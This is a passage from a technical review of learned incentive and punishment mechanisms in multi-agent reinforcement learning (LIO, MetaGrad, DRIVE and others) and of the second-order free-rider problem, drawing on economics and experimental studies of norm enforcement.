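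∇_φ J = Σⱼ (∇_φ θ̂ⱼ) · (∇_θ̂ⱼ J)

The first factor is how much a change in the incentive function would have shifted agent j's update. The owner can calculate it by differentiating the update formula, which gives η Σₜ ∇ⱼ log πⱼ(aⱼₜ) · ∇_φ Gⱼₜ. The second factor is how much J depends on agent j's new policy, and the owner estimates it from the new play.

For the one-number players from the Prisoner's Dilemma, the planner's gradient is the same as the one the look-ahead rule gave. Each player cooperates with probability 0.25, learns with a step size of 0.01 and receives s for cooperating. If a player cooperated in step 1, each extra unit of s would have raised its parameter by 0.0075. If it defected, s made no difference. The average increase is therefore about 0.0019 per unit of s. A unit change in the parameter is worth 0.375 to the group, so the planner's gradient is 0.0007 per player and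 0.0014 for two.

For small steps and known payoffs, the two methods therefore agree. They differ in longer games, where steps are larger and all gradients come from noisy samples of play. There, the look-ahead rule relies on a prediction about policies that the agents are about to replace, while LIO and MetaGrad use samples of play from the new policies.

### Every agent pays the others

A LIO agent consists of two separate parts. Its policy chooses actions and tries to maximise everything the agent receives, including rewards from others. Its incentive function looks at the agent's own observation and at the others' actions, and gives each of them a reward between zero and a cap. LIO agents can't punish. The incentive function maximises

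(the agent's own return from the game) − α × (everything it paid out).

Each agent thus has a selfish reason to make others cooperate. The parameter α sets how heavily an agent's payments count against it, and Yang and colleagues found it hard to set. If α is too large, the agent stops paying before anyone has learned what the payments do. If it is zero, the agent may make payments that achieve nothing. They used zero in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so payments there were free, and 0.0001 in their largest game. Payments counted at full value only in the Escape Room, and even there the agent learned from costs at a tenth of the learning rate it used for benefits.

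In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two LIO agents provably converge to mutual cooperation. In the version used, a player gains 1 by defecting, whatever its partner does, but loses 2 if its partner defects. Each update therefore raises the reward an agent gives its partner for cooperating and lowers the reward for defecting, until the difference exceeds the 1 gained by defecting. The proof leaves out what agents lose by giving rewards. In 20 simulated runs, the agents came close to the best joint payoff of −2.

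The result was different when one LIO agent met an ordinary learner. The LIO agent rewarded the other for cooperating but defected itself, for a joint payoff near −3. This behavior fits the LIO agent's objective because the objective does not include the partner's payoff, and the agent cannot reward itself for cooperating.

### The Escape Room

The Escape Room makes the problem harder by requiring different agents to do different things. N agents start in the middle of a room with a lever and a door. An agent that leaves through the door gets a reward of 10, but the door opens only if M other agents pull the lever, and each of them loses 1 for doing so. If fewer than M are at the lever, every agent that moves loses 1. An episode ends when an agent gets out or after five steps.

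With two agents and one required at the lever, the best total reward is 10 − 1 = 9. With three agents and two required at the lever, it is 8. LIO agents came close to both values over 20 runs. One agent became the winner and rewarded the others for pulling the lever, but eventually received almost nothing from them.

Ordinary policy-gradient learners stayed where they were or headed for the closed door, and their total reward was negative. Giving them an extra action that transfers reward to another agent helped only sometimes. Yang and colleagues tried fixed transfers of 1.1, 1.5 and 2 as well as freely chosen amounts, and the results varied widely between runs because a transfer takes time to affect the recipient's behaviour. Agents using LOLA, the look-ahead method for players, also succeeded only sometimes when they had these actions.

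An asymmetric version of the game isolates the effect of waiting for the update. Only one agent can use the door, and the other, an ordinary learner, can only pull the lever or stay put. LIO quickly reached a total near 9, while LOLA found the solution in 2 of 20 runs. When a variant of LIO used a single episode for both the agents' update and its own, the agent giving incentives earned less, its results varied more, and it gave larger incentives than necessary. The second episode therefore made a difference, at least in this game.

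The agent at the lever ended with an average reward slightly below zero, although it would have received zero by staying put. It had learned to pull the lever when the incentives were high. Later it explored less and rarely tried staying put, so the LIO agent could give it less than the 1 it lost on each pull. The total reward was high and the arrangement looked stable, but the agent at the lever lost a little each time. Recipients cannot refuse an incentive in LIO, and Yang and colleagues leave open how to stop an agent from using its incentive function to exploit others.

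### How far LIO had to scale

The largest group in the LIO experiments had five agents, with three needed at the lever. They reached the optimum of 17. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that LIO scales well, since the computation needed for the gradient grows only linearly with the number of agents.

This is true for each agent, because the sum in the gradient has one term for every recipient. But if all N agents use LIO, the group computes N(N − 1) terms, which is 2 for two agents, 20 for five and 90 for ten. The claim also doesn't cover the number of episodes the agents need, which noise from other agents' choices would affect.

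Cleanup, the most demanding of the three games, had only two agents. They move around a grid with a river on one side and an orchard on the other, and get a reward of 1 for each apple they pick. Waste builds up in the river, and the more there is, the more slowly apples grow, until none grow. An agent can clear waste only at the river, where it can't pick apples, so cleaning mostly benefits the other agent. Every episode starts with too much waste and no apples.

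On a 7×7 and a 10×10 map, the LIO agents divided the work. One cleaned, and the other collected almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Their total reward approached that of a system trained centrally to maximise the joint reward. Ordinary learners with actions for rewarding each other learned to clean, but then both ran for the apples. Agents that dislike unequal rewards had a similar problem.

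The researchers also paired the harvester with scripted partners at intervals to test which behaviour it had learned to reward. After 10,000, 30,000 and 35,000 episodes, it gave much more reward to a partner that removed waste than to one that fired the cleaning beam and missed. After 40,000 episodes, it also rewarded misses. Its real partner hardly ever missed by then, so the harvester may have forgotten the difference. An incentive function stays accurate only for behaviour that still occurs, and other behaviour becomes rare once a group has settled into cooperation.

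### One planner for the whole group

MetaGrad moves the incentive function to a planner. The gradient is the same, except that J is now social welfare and the planner subtracts the cost of its payments. The agents are ordinary learners that cannot pay each other. Each episode shows the planner the effect of the agents' last update and gives the agents data for the next one, so the planner needs no extra episodes to measure that effect.

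In the Escape Room, the planner set three numbers in each situation, one for each action an agent can take. Agents that take the same action receive the same amount, so the planner has three outputs however many agents there are. Yang and colleagues say this is why the method can handle larger groups.

They tested five agents with two needed at the lever, and ten agents with five needed. The planner's best possible result is the agents' total payoff minus what it pays:

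- five agents: 30 for the three who leave, minus 2 for pulling the lever, minus 2 in payments, or 26;
- ten agents: 50 minus 5 minus 5, or 40.

MetaGrad came close to both. Each agent at the lever received a payment just above 1 and had no reason to run for the door, because it would have closed as soon as one of them left. The result is efficient but very unequal, with five agents earning 10 each and the other five roughly breaking even.

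The largest group in either paper has ten agents, and they play a game in which cooperation is worthwhile only if enough others cooperate. The game is fairly easy for the planner, however. Suppose all ten agents begin by choosing among the three actions at random. In about 20% of first moves, the group is exactly one agent short of the number needed at the lever, so the planner soon learns that pulling it can be valuable. If nine of the ten had to pull, one more agent would make up the number in only 0.09% of first moves. In nearly all the others, the planner would observe only that one more agent had lost 1.

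Waiting to see how the players act after an update would not help the planner much in such a game. In the ten-player Stag Hunt, the look-ahead planner learns to reward the players for staying out, and a planner that observes play after a single learning step would do the same.

The main alternative in the experiments was a planner that learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, treating incentives as its actions. In the Escape Room it failed in seven of eight runs, for the same reason that the payment actions failed. The one successful run used the same random seed that had been used to choose the method's settings. In Cleanup, again with two agents on the 7×7 map, the agents behaved selfishly under this planner, while MetaGrad got one of them to clean and came close to the performance of a single policy controlling both.

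Yang and colleagues also extended the 2018 planner to the two-agent Escape Room, where it learned more slowly than MetaGrad and became unstable. They stopped these runs after 6,000 episodes. They kept the original planner's single-layer network, so part of the difference in performance may come from the network.

### When incentives take a long time to work

The third test of MetaGrad was a simulated economy. Agents with different levels of skill gather materials, trade them and build houses for money. The planner sets the tax rates for seven income brackets and divides all the revenue equally among the agents. The planner aims to maximize productivity multiplied by equality, rather than the sum of payoffs. The economy is not known to be a social dilemma, so this test is weaker evidence on cooperation.

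MetaGrad's taxes led to a higher score than either the United States federal rates or an ordinary reinforcement-learning planner. Equality was lower than under the federal rates, but productivity was higher, and even the less skilled agents earned more because they sold more. However, when the agents had first learned in an economy without taxes, the score dropped abruptly in one of the four runs.

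In the first 1,300 episodes of that last experiment, the planner raised its score quickly by taxing skilled agents so heavily that everyone ended up with almost the same income. The agents had not yet adjusted their work. When they did, productivity collapsed, reaching its lowest point around episode 8,900, and the planner then took tens of thousands of episodes to find better tax rates.

MetaGrad can in principle differentiate through several updates in a row, but all its experiments used one. A planner that looks one update ahead will tend to choose incentives whose benefits appear quickly and whose drawbacks appear later.

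*The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) extended the planner's horizon to the participants' entire learning process. In an inner loop, new participants learn for 10 or 50 steps while the planner's policy stays fixed. In an outer loop, the planner adjusts its policy to improve its return over all of those steps, and the next participants start from scratch.

The planner has two versions. The first has access to the participants' inner workings and differentiates through all of their learning steps. The second observes only what happens in the game. It runs the participants' learning loop 256 times, each time with a random variation of its policy, and shifts its policy towards the variations that did well. With 50 learning steps per loop, each planner update takes 12,800 steps instead of 50.

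Both versions did about as well as the best known strategy in 11 of 12 two-player games, and better in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In these games, though, the "planner" was one of the two players and maximised its own payoff. The test with more players was a public goods game for four participants with unequal endowments. The pool grew by a factor of 1.6, and the planner divided it to maximise the total payoff. The paper reports results for this game only for the version with full access.

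Over 50 runs, the learned rule for dividing the pool led to higher payoffs than equal shares, random shares and two kinds of proportional shares. Its advantage over shares proportional to contributions is surprising. Under that rule, each unit contributed returns 1.6 to the participant who contributed it, so contributing everything is already the best choice, and no rule could do better in the long run. But the participants had only ten learning steps. With the experiment's step size, a participant with an endowment of 1 would raise its contribution by 60 percentage points in that time, and one with an endowment of 0.2 by only 12. The learned rule probably gained its advantage by making participants learn faster.

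Balaguer and colleagues then tested the rule on 236 groups of four people, who played ten rounds for real money. It did better than the alternatives, much as it had in the simulations. When a player dropped out, random actions replaced theirs. The researchers excluded these random actions, which made up 39% of all responses, from the analysis, but the remaining players had still played alongside them.

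Another approach skips the learning process and works with its end point. Thoma and colleagues did this with a network that predicts the equilibrium. *Deep Incentive Design* is meant to cover a whole class of games at once, whereas MetaGrad has to be trained separately for each game. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also treats the agents' learning as finished, and gives a convergence guarantee for this kind of planner even if the agents have several equally good policies. But agents take a long time to finish learning, so Yang and colleagues chose single updates instead of waiting.

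### Incentives without a model of the learners

Two papers from January 2026 leave out the calculation of how agents learn. In the first, *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) still use one designer. They wanted agents that would preserve a shared resource through shocks, and began with 500 recordings of two agents moving at random around an apple tree. Apples grew back faster when more remained, and a shock removed some of them halfway through each recording.

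They scored each recording on consumption, remaining apples, inequality and the time agents went without food, in each case relative to a run without the shock. The overall score is a harmonic mean, so that one bad result pulls it down. A reward function R then had to reproduce the ranking. For any pair in which recording A ranked above recording B, training minimised

max(0, δ − [ΣR(A) − ΣR(B)]),

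where the sums run over all the states in a recording and δ is a required margin. Finally, new agents learned from this shared reward plus a reward for their own apples.

The researchers tried 27 variants. The best used six hand-picked features, such as the number of apples left and each agent's distance to the nearest one. They then tested two agents in 500 episodes with three kinds of shock: the removal of apples, slower regrowth and a period in which one agent moved at random. The agents ate the last apple in 13.2% of these episodes. They ate more overall than agents with ordinary rewards, and their episodes lasted longer. They were significantly more resilient than ordinary learners, but not significantly more resilient than QMIX, a standard method for training teams.

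A larger map had four agents and three trees:

| 50 episodes, four agents | Shared and own reward | Own reward only | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ate the last apple | 6 | 25 | 50 |
| Apples eaten, average | 22.9 | 16.7 | 14.5 |
| Steps before the episode ended (at most 2,000) | 1,923 | 1,450 | 760 |
| Resilience score | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.27 |

The difference in resilience between the first two columns was not statistically significant, but the agents with the shared reward ate significantly more and lasted significantly longer. The shared part of the reward depends only on the state of the map, so computing it doesn't require identifying who took too much. As with every group reward, an agent's own contribution therefore becomes harder to detect as the group grows. Four agents are too few to show how serious this problem is. The scoring also requires full knowledge of the map and of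 when each shock begins.

The second paper, *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, leaves incentives to the agents but replaces learned payments with a fixed rule called DRIVE. An agent that did at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with the difference between its own recent average reward and the reported reward. The reporting agent adds the lowest reply it received to its reward, and each neighbour subtracts the lowest reply it gave from its own.

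In the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, a lone defector reports T. The exploited partner, whose average is S, replies with S − T. This swaps their payoffs, leaving the defector with S and the cooperator with T. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating then earns 3 against a cooperator, while defecting earns 0. Against a defector, cooperating earns 4 and defecting earns 1. If all payoffs double, the replies double too, so nobody has to adjust the rule.

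The rule also works in the ten-player version, but it gives a weaker incentive to cooperate. A lone defector earns 4 and each of the nine cooperators earns 2.67. After the exchange, the defector is left with 2.67, compared with 3 for cooperating. The advantage of cooperating is therefore 0.33, down from 3 in the smaller game. Each cooperator gains 1.33, so the exchange adds 12 in total and takes away only 1.33. This is harmless if the numbers are signals inside a training program. If they were money, somebody would have to supply the other 10.67.

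The experiments covered the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Coin Game with two and four agents, and Harvest, in which 12 agents pick apples that grow back only if other apples remain nearby. With constant rewards, DRIVE was among the best methods in all of these games. In Harvest, it did slightly worse than MATE, a rule in which agents exchange tokens of a fixed value.

Further experiments changed the scale of the rewards during training. In one schedule rewards grew to five times their original size, in another they shrank to 2%, and in a third they started at ten times the original and rose in steps. Agents using DRIVE cooperated about as well as before under these three schedules. A fourth schedule repeatedly brought rewards close to zero, which caused brief dips in their cooperation. MATE's cooperation fell in every case except the growing rewards in Harvest. LIO's performance was stable in the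 four-agent Coin Game but deteriorated in the other three settings.

Learned incentives have the weakness that they can stop working when a game's payoffs change. In the original LIO experiments, for example, an agent could give a reward of at most 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the temptation to defect was 1. If all payoffs were ten times as large, no permitted reward would be enough to offset the temptation. Even without a cap, the incentive function would have to relearn how much to give after each change.

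DRIVE's robustness depends on agents reporting their rewards honestly. The paper's analysis of the two-player game shows that a defector keeps the temptation payoff T if it doesn't report its reward. False replies can also punish agents that did nothing wrong. The agents in the experiments were programmed to follow the protocol, but agents from different owners might not follow it.

### What the owner has to know, pay and want

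The table puts the five systems side by side. The group sizes are the largest in each system's own tests.

| System | Who sets the incentives | Largest group | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIO | every agent | 5 | own payoff, minus payments |
| MetaGrad | a planner | 10 | social welfare, minus payments |
| Balaguer and colleagues | a planner | 4 | total payoff while participants learn |
| Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues | a designer, before training | 4 | resilience to shocks |
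| DRIVE | every agent, by a fixed rule | 12 | none of its own |

A central planner needs less information in total than a group of LIO agents. To differentiate through ten agents' updates, a planner needs ten models of how an agent learns, while ten LIO agents need nine each. In their main experiments, LIO and MetaGrad had access to the other agents' parameters. Yang and colleagues also tested LIO agents that estimated these parameters from behaviour. Those agents solved the two- and three-player Escape Rooms more slowly, and they still had access to the others' observations and rewards. This information is hard to get when agents have different owners, but a planner with some authority may find it easier to obtain.

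A planner also has only one incentive function to tune, instead of one for each agent. To tune MetaGrad, Yang and colleagues started with 128 combinations of settings and repeatedly discarded the worse half. This is possible in a simulation but hardly possible with other people's agents, which learn from each failed attempt. The Good Shepherd planner depends on simulation even more, because it starts over thousands of times with new participants.

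A planner needs a source of money for the incentives it pays. In the ten-agent Escape Room, it pays about 5 to produce a total reward of 45, so a fee of little more than 1 from each of the five agents that leave would cover these payments. LIO needs no such fee, because the agents that benefit pay the incentives themselves.

A planner and a LIO agent differ most in their goals. A planner can pursue total welfare, or welfare combined with equality, as in the tax experiment. A LIO agent pursues its own payoff, and the group does well only if the agent's private gain from another's cooperation exceeds the rewards it must give to get it. The experiments mostly met this condition in the simplest way. In the Escape Rooms for two and three agents and in Cleanup, exactly one agent stood to gain, so it could not leave the rewards for another agent to provide.

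Only the five-agent Escape Room had two winners. Each gained 10, and the three agents at the lever needed a total reward of little more than 3, so either winner would have gained overall even by rewarding all three alone. In the ten-player Prisoner's Dilemma, one more cooperator is worth only 1/3 to each of the others, which is less than the reward of 1 needed to persuade that player.

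## Why each agent leaves the rewarding and punishing to others

In Baumann and colleagues' two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, a partner's cooperation is worth 3 to a player, and a reward slightly above 1 secures it. A player who offers this reward gains almost 2 and needs no planner. In the ten-player version, the necessary reward is the same, but the cooperation it brings is worth only 1/3 to each of the other nine players. If only one player offers the reward, that player loses about 0.67.

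Paying more players doesn't help. Rewarding all nine others would cost slightly more than 9 and bring in 3. But the nine players who benefit from one player's cooperation gain 3 in total, so they would all be better off if they split the cost of rewarding that player, which is slightly more than 1. Three players would lose by sharing this cost, because their gains add up to exactly 1. Four could each pay slightly more than 0.25 and receive 0.33, a net gain of about 0.08, while the other five would each receive 0.33 without paying.

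The table extends the game to other group sizes. Cooperating still lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the others' combined payoff by 3.

| Players | Value of one player's cooperation to each other player | Net result for a lone payer | Fewest payers who gain by sharing the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | +2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | +0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | just below 0 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.33 | −0.67 | 4 |
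| 100 | 0.03 | −0.97 | 34 |

A lone payer therefore gains only in groups of two or three. In large groups, about a third of the others have to share the cost. This share would be higher if the ten-player game had kept the two-player game's contribution and multiplier (c = 4 and r = 1.5). One player's cooperation would then be worth 0.6 to each of the others and require a reward of 3.4, so at least six of the other nine players would have to pay.

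### A dilemma about solving the dilemma

Second-order free-riding is enjoying the cooperation that others' rewards and punishments produce without helping to provide them. The idea goes back to a gap in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) by the economist Mancur Olson. Olson argued that self-interested members of a large group will not act in their common interest unless a "selective incentive" treats those who contribute differently from those who don't. Oliver (1980), in *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives for Collective Action*, pointed out that Olson had explained how such an incentive affects the person who receives it, but not why anyone would offer it. Whoever offers it benefits the whole group, and the other members can enjoy this benefit without helping.

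One possible conclusion is that selective incentives cannot solve the problem at all. If it is always irrational to contribute to a common good, it must also be irrational to pay others to contribute. Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer dismissed the importance of selective incentives on these grounds in 1970. Oliver replied that the two decisions have different costs and benefits, so a person may have good reason to reward others for something that they would not do themselves. In a simple form of Oliver's model, using an incentive is rational if

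E′[G(k)] − E[G(k)] > U.

Here G(k) is what the user gains when k others cooperate, E′ and E are the averages with and without the incentive, and U is the cost of using it. In the two-player game, a reward that makes a player who was certain to defect cooperate instead raises G by 3 at a cost of about 1. The player giving the reward may well defect, since defecting still earns 1 more than cooperating. In the ten-player game, the same reward raises G by only 1/3, so the condition fails.

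In 1986, Toshio Yamagishi studied the problem in experiments on sanctioning systems. In *Collective Action and the Second-Order Free-Rider Problem*, Heckathorn (1989) concluded that cooperation in sanctioning is surprisingly robust compared with cooperation in the original dilemma. He also suggested that hypocrisy may play a crucial part in getting collective action started. The LIO agent that rewarded an ordinary learner for cooperating while defecting itself was a hypocrite in this sense. With the payoffs above, such an agent would earn almost 3 per round, compared with almost 2 if it rewarded its partner and also cooperated.

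People sometimes solve the second-order problem by adding another layer of incentives. Oliver's example is workplace fund-raising, in which business leaders receive luncheons and thank-you notices in newspapers for getting their employees to contribute. But somebody has to provide these rewards too, so the same problem arises one level higher.

### When the argument holds

The argument that each agent will leave enforcement to others rests on three premises:

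1. Rewarding or punishing costs the agent that does it.
2. The resulting cooperation also benefits agents that didn't help to pay for it.
3. Rewards and punishments from other agents would work just as well, and one agent's own contribution to them is rarely decisive.

If all three conditions hold, each agent does better by leaving the rewarding and punishing to the others. When every agent does this, nobody rewards or punishes, and the original dilemma returns.

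Enforcement is not always costly. Oliver mentions singers at protest rallies, whose performance costs the same however many people come, and who may gain from the exposure. A threat of punishment can also cost nothing beyond making it, if everyone cooperates and nobody has to be punished. In *Civic Engagement as a Second-Order Public Good*, Kamei, Putterman and Tyran let participants build a sanctioning scheme through voluntary effort, and participants kept up a high level of effort when its cost was low relative to the benefits of the public good.

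In the ten-player Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who punishes defectors loses much more when defection is common. Suppose one player fines every defector 1.1 and loses the same amount itself for each fine. When the nine others cooperate 25% of the time, the punisher loses about 7.4 per round through fining and gains 0.75 from their cooperation. When they cooperate 95% of the time, it loses 0.5 and gains 2.85. One player could therefore profit from maintaining cooperation that already exists, but would take large losses to establish it. A player who rewards cooperators instead gives up more as cooperation spreads.

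An agent has reasons to neglect a threat of punishment even when maintaining it takes few resources. Oliver counts the effort of detecting violators as part of the burden of enforcement, and this effort is necessary even when violations are rare. If a group needs only 90% of its members to cooperate and more than 90% do, the enforcer can save money by not checking for violators. Defection then spreads until it endangers the common good and enforcement becomes worthwhile again. Oliver sees such cycles in law enforcement and in the immunisation of schoolchildren. People may also retaliate against those who punish them, which adds to the burden of punishing.

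The premise that others share the benefit does not hold with two players, because each is the only one who benefits from the other's cooperation. *The Free Rider Problem* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma to an exchange in which one person has a car and the other has $5,000. Each would like to have both, but neither can get the other's property for nothing if each can make their own action depend on the other's.

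The same applies to some of the games in which Yang and colleagues tested LIO. In the two- and three-player Escape Rooms, only the agent that left through the door stood to gain. LIO's success there shows that an agent can learn to reward others for their help when it is the only one to benefit, but not whether it would learn to do so when it could leave the rewarding to another agent.

A player can also have reason to contribute to a reward when its contribution decides whether the reward is given. Suppose the nine players who would benefit from the tenth's cooperation can each pledge slightly more than 0.25 towards a reward, and the pledges are collected only if at least four players make one. A player who knows that exactly three others have pledged should join them, because it gives up just over 0.25 and secures a benefit of 0.33. If four others have already pledged, a fifth player would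 give up the same amount and gain nothing by it.

Players who cannot predict the others' pledges have to decide by the average payoff from pledging. If each of the other eight pledges a third of the time, a player's pledge is decisive in 27% of rounds and unnecessary in 26%. An unnecessary pledge loses three times as much as a decisive one gains, so pledging loses about 0.04 per round on average. In a group of a hundred, where the reward needs 34 pledges, a pledge is decisive in only 9% of rounds under the same assumption. Larger groups thus weaken the incentive to enforce by reducing each player's benefit and by making each player's pledge less likely to be decisive.

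### Ten learners who can also punish

*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2021) studies learning agents that have to do the punishing themselves. Ten agents play a public goods game with a contribution of 1 and a multiplier of 3, as in the ten-player example at the beginning. Each agent can contribute, defect, stay out of the game for a fixed payoff of 1, or contribute and also pay to punish defectors.

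Write x_C, x_D, x_N and x_P for the shares of contributors, defectors, non-participants and punishers. Every participant receives

B = 3(x_C + x_P)/(1 − x_N)

from the common good. The table gives the payoffs, with an example in which four agents punish, five only contribute and one defects.

| Strategy | Payoff | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor | B − 1 | 1.70 |
| Defector | B − 2x_P | 1.90 |
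| Non-participant | 1 | 1.00 |
| Punisher | B − 1 − 0.35x_D | 1.665 |

In this model, each punisher gives up only 0.035 of its own payoff to take 0.2 from a defector. In the example, the defector would earn 2 by contributing instead, so four punishers are just enough to deter it. With three, it would earn 2.1 by defecting and have no reason to change.

Dong and colleagues first left out the punishers and trained the agents independently with REINFORCE, the trial-and-error algorithm described at the beginning. The share of cooperating agents kept rising and falling because the most rewarding choice depended on what the other agents did. Among nine contributors, an agent earns 2.7 by defecting and 2 by contributing, so defection spreads. Once most agents defect, the common good is worth little and staying out earns an agent more. But when almost everyone has left, a lone contributor keeps the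 whole return on its contribution and earns 2, twice as much as a non-participant, so contributing becomes attractive again.

The option of staying out causes this cycle, so the cycle alone is not evidence of second-order free-riding. Without that option, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma of Baumann and colleagues, the same kind of learner settles into defection.

Second-order free-riding appears once punishment is available. A punisher and an ordinary contributor receive the same amount from the common good and make the same contribution, but only the punisher pays to punish. Let θ_j,D be the probability that agent j defects, k = 0.35 the cost of punishing and n = 10 the number of agents. For agent i, the payoff gradient for punishing minus the gradient for contributing without punishing is

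−(k/n) Σ_{j≠i} θ_j,D.

This is negative whenever any other agent might defect, regardless of how many agents punish. If the nine others each defect 75% of the time, an agent earns 0.24 more per round by leaving the punishing to others. Learners therefore shift from punishing towards only contributing. When too few punishers remain, defecting again earns more than contributing, and the cycle resumes. Dong and colleagues report that no initial mix of strategies led to stable cooperation, even when they changed the model's parameters one at a time by 20%.

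Their formula allows an exception if nobody defects. The difference is then zero, because punishers give up no payoff. In a group with no defectors and at least five punishers, every agent faces at least four punishers besides itself, so none has an incentive to change. But if some punishers drifted into merely contributing, no agent would have an incentive to replace them. Learners that explore also defect now and then, and punishing them lowers the punisher's payoff. If each of the others defects in 1% of rounds, an agent gains about 0.003 per round by not punishing. The number of punishers could therefore fall slowly while the group still cooperated almost perfectly, until losing another punisher made defection profitable.

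### Does looking ahead help?

The formula compares payoffs within a single round, so it leaves out the purpose of punishment, which is to change what the other agents learn. LIO agents do consider their influence on others' learning when they set their rewards. Dong and colleagues examined a version of the model in which each agent has one probability of contributing and another of punishing, nobody can stay out, and a punisher anticipates the others' next learning step. They found that looking ahead can make punishing worthwhile, depending on how quickly the others learn.

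With the parameters above and a step size of 0.01, the effect is small. If an agent goes from never punishing to always punishing, each other agent's probability of contributing rises by 0.002 in the next step. Each of these rises adds 0.0006 to the punisher's payoff. If the others contribute 25% of the time, the punisher loses 0.026 per other agent by punishing, over 40 times as much as it gains. The gain covers the loss within one step only if the others already contribute about 98% of the time. The ratio of gain to loss is also inversely proportional to group size, so it would be half as large with twenty agents.

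A calculation that stops after one step underestimates the benefit of punishing. An agent that has become slightly more likely to contribute may stay that way for many rounds, and the punisher benefits in each one. A punisher that looked further ahead would therefore have a stronger reason to punish. It would still prefer that another agent do it, since the others' learning depends only on the total punishment they expect.

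### Cleanup with more than two agents

Yang and colleagues had tested LIO in Cleanup only with pairs of agents, so the one harvester could not leave rewarding the cleaner to another agent. Dong and colleagues ran LIO with three, five and ten agents, using the original code and settings tuned for this family of games. The group of three learned to cooperate within two million time steps, but LIO was less effective in the larger groups.

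Second-order free-riding would produce this pattern, because several harvesters can benefit from the same cleaner. However, the games differed in more than the number of agents. From three to five agents, the map grew from 10×10 to 25×18 cells, episodes became twice as long, and the base probability of apples growing back fell from 0.3 to 0.05. Any of these changes could have made the game harder to learn. The comparison between five and ten agents is less confounded, since the main other difference was a map almost twice as wide. But adding agents also makes each agent's learning signal noisier, so even this comparison cannot isolate the effect of free-riding.

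Dong and colleagues observed free-riding more directly in their learning system. Its agents can reward or punish each other, and learn to do so from their game payoff minus the cost of the incentives. Unlike LIO agents, they don't calculate how an incentive will change the recipient's next update. A later section describes the system's remedy for second-order free-riding.

In a group of five, one agent learned to reward those that cleaned the river. Others typically gave no rewards but still benefited from the additional apples. The group's total reward oscillated during this phase, from about 2 million to 3.3 million time steps, before the remedy took full effect.

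This happened even though an agent gave up only a tenth of what the recipient gained or lost when it provided an incentive. Dong and colleagues chose this ratio because agents didn't want to provide incentives at higher ratios and provided too many at lower ones. At this ratio, even a player acting alone in the ten-player Prisoner's Dilemma would gain by rewarding others, since it would give up about 0.1 for cooperation worth 0.33. So an agent is still tempted to leave incentives to others even when it would gain by providing them itself.

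When Dong and colleagues removed the remedy, the rewards that cleaners received in the three-agent game fluctuated widely throughout training. With five and ten agents, the system without the remedy performed worse than every method they compared it with, including ordinary selfish learners.

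## Coordination among several punishers

In the ten-player Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who provides the whole incentive for another to cooperate ends up worse off. Even if the benefit were large enough that each agent would rather punish a defector itself than leave the defection unpunished, the group would still have to settle who punishes, how much and for what. A single planner makes all these decisions, but several punishers can fail to punish, punish too much, or punish in ways that work against each other.

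### When everyone waits for somebody else

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analyses a game in which one volunteer is enough to secure a benefit b for everyone in the group. The volunteer bears a cost c, which is smaller than b. If nobody volunteers, nobody gets anything. When the game is applied to punishment, any one of N agents can stop a defector. Each agent does best to punish if nobody else will and to hold back if somebody else will, so there is no dominant strategy.

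The game has N equilibria in which exactly one agent acts. Identical agents that cannot communicate have no obvious way to choose among them. There is also a symmetric equilibrium, in which each agent abstains with the same probability z. An agent that acts gets b − c for certain. An agent that abstains gets b unless all N − 1 others abstain too, which is b(1 − z^(N−1)) on average. Agents are willing to randomise only if the two are equal, so

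z = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)).

Nobody acts with probability z^N. The table shows the results for a cost of 1 and a benefit of 4.

| Agents | Each agent acts | Nobody acts | Exactly one acts | Several act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 6% | 38% | 56% |
| 10 | 14% | 21% | 36% | 43% |
| 100 | 1.4% | 25% | 35% | 41% |

The chance that nobody punishes is more than three times as high with ten potential punishers as with two. The ten agents also waste effort, because two or more of them act in 43% of cases. Diekmann points out that payoffs in this equilibrium are very low. Each agent earns 3 on average, the same as if it always acted, so the group earns 30 in total. With one reliable volunteer, the group would earn 39.

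Learning agents can move away from the symmetric equilibrium. With two players, as in Chicken, one learner ends up always acting and the other never acting. The same happens in larger groups, but more slowly. In a group of ten, one agent's behaviour matters less to another because eight more might also act. For the one-number learners with a step size of 0.01, a small difference near the equilibrium doubles in about 500 steps with two agents and about 4,000 with ten.

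### Who punishes when people have to decide

Przepiorka and Diekmann (2018), in *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement*, tested these predictions with 252 participants. One member of each group could steal 50 units from each of the others. Any victim could then pay 25 units to recover the money for all the victims. In the symmetric equilibrium, each victim acts 50% of the time if there are two victims and 16% of the time if there are five.

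Participants acted 47% of the time when there were two victims and 24% of the time when there were five. Individuals held back in the larger groups, but less than predicted, and the groups recovered the money about as often with five victims as with two. If five people each acted independently 24% of the time, at least one would act in 75% of cases, compared with the predicted 58%. The larger groups did worse, however, at having exactly one victim act.

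Victims coordinated better when punishing cost one of them 25 and the others 35. The others then mostly let the low-cost victim punish, though this pattern took longer to develop in larger groups. Over 15 rounds, the low-cost victim punished 88% of the time with two victims and 73% with five. In the last five rounds, the rates were 90% and 84%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

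*Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors* (Diekmann and Przepiorka, 2015) had earlier shown that this also reduces theft, in an experiment where each group had one potential thief and three potential punishers.

| | Equal costs | One cheaper punisher |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person punished | 73% | 81% |
| Exactly one person punished | 50% | 66% |
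| Thefts, once thieves also faced a penalty | 39% | 21% |

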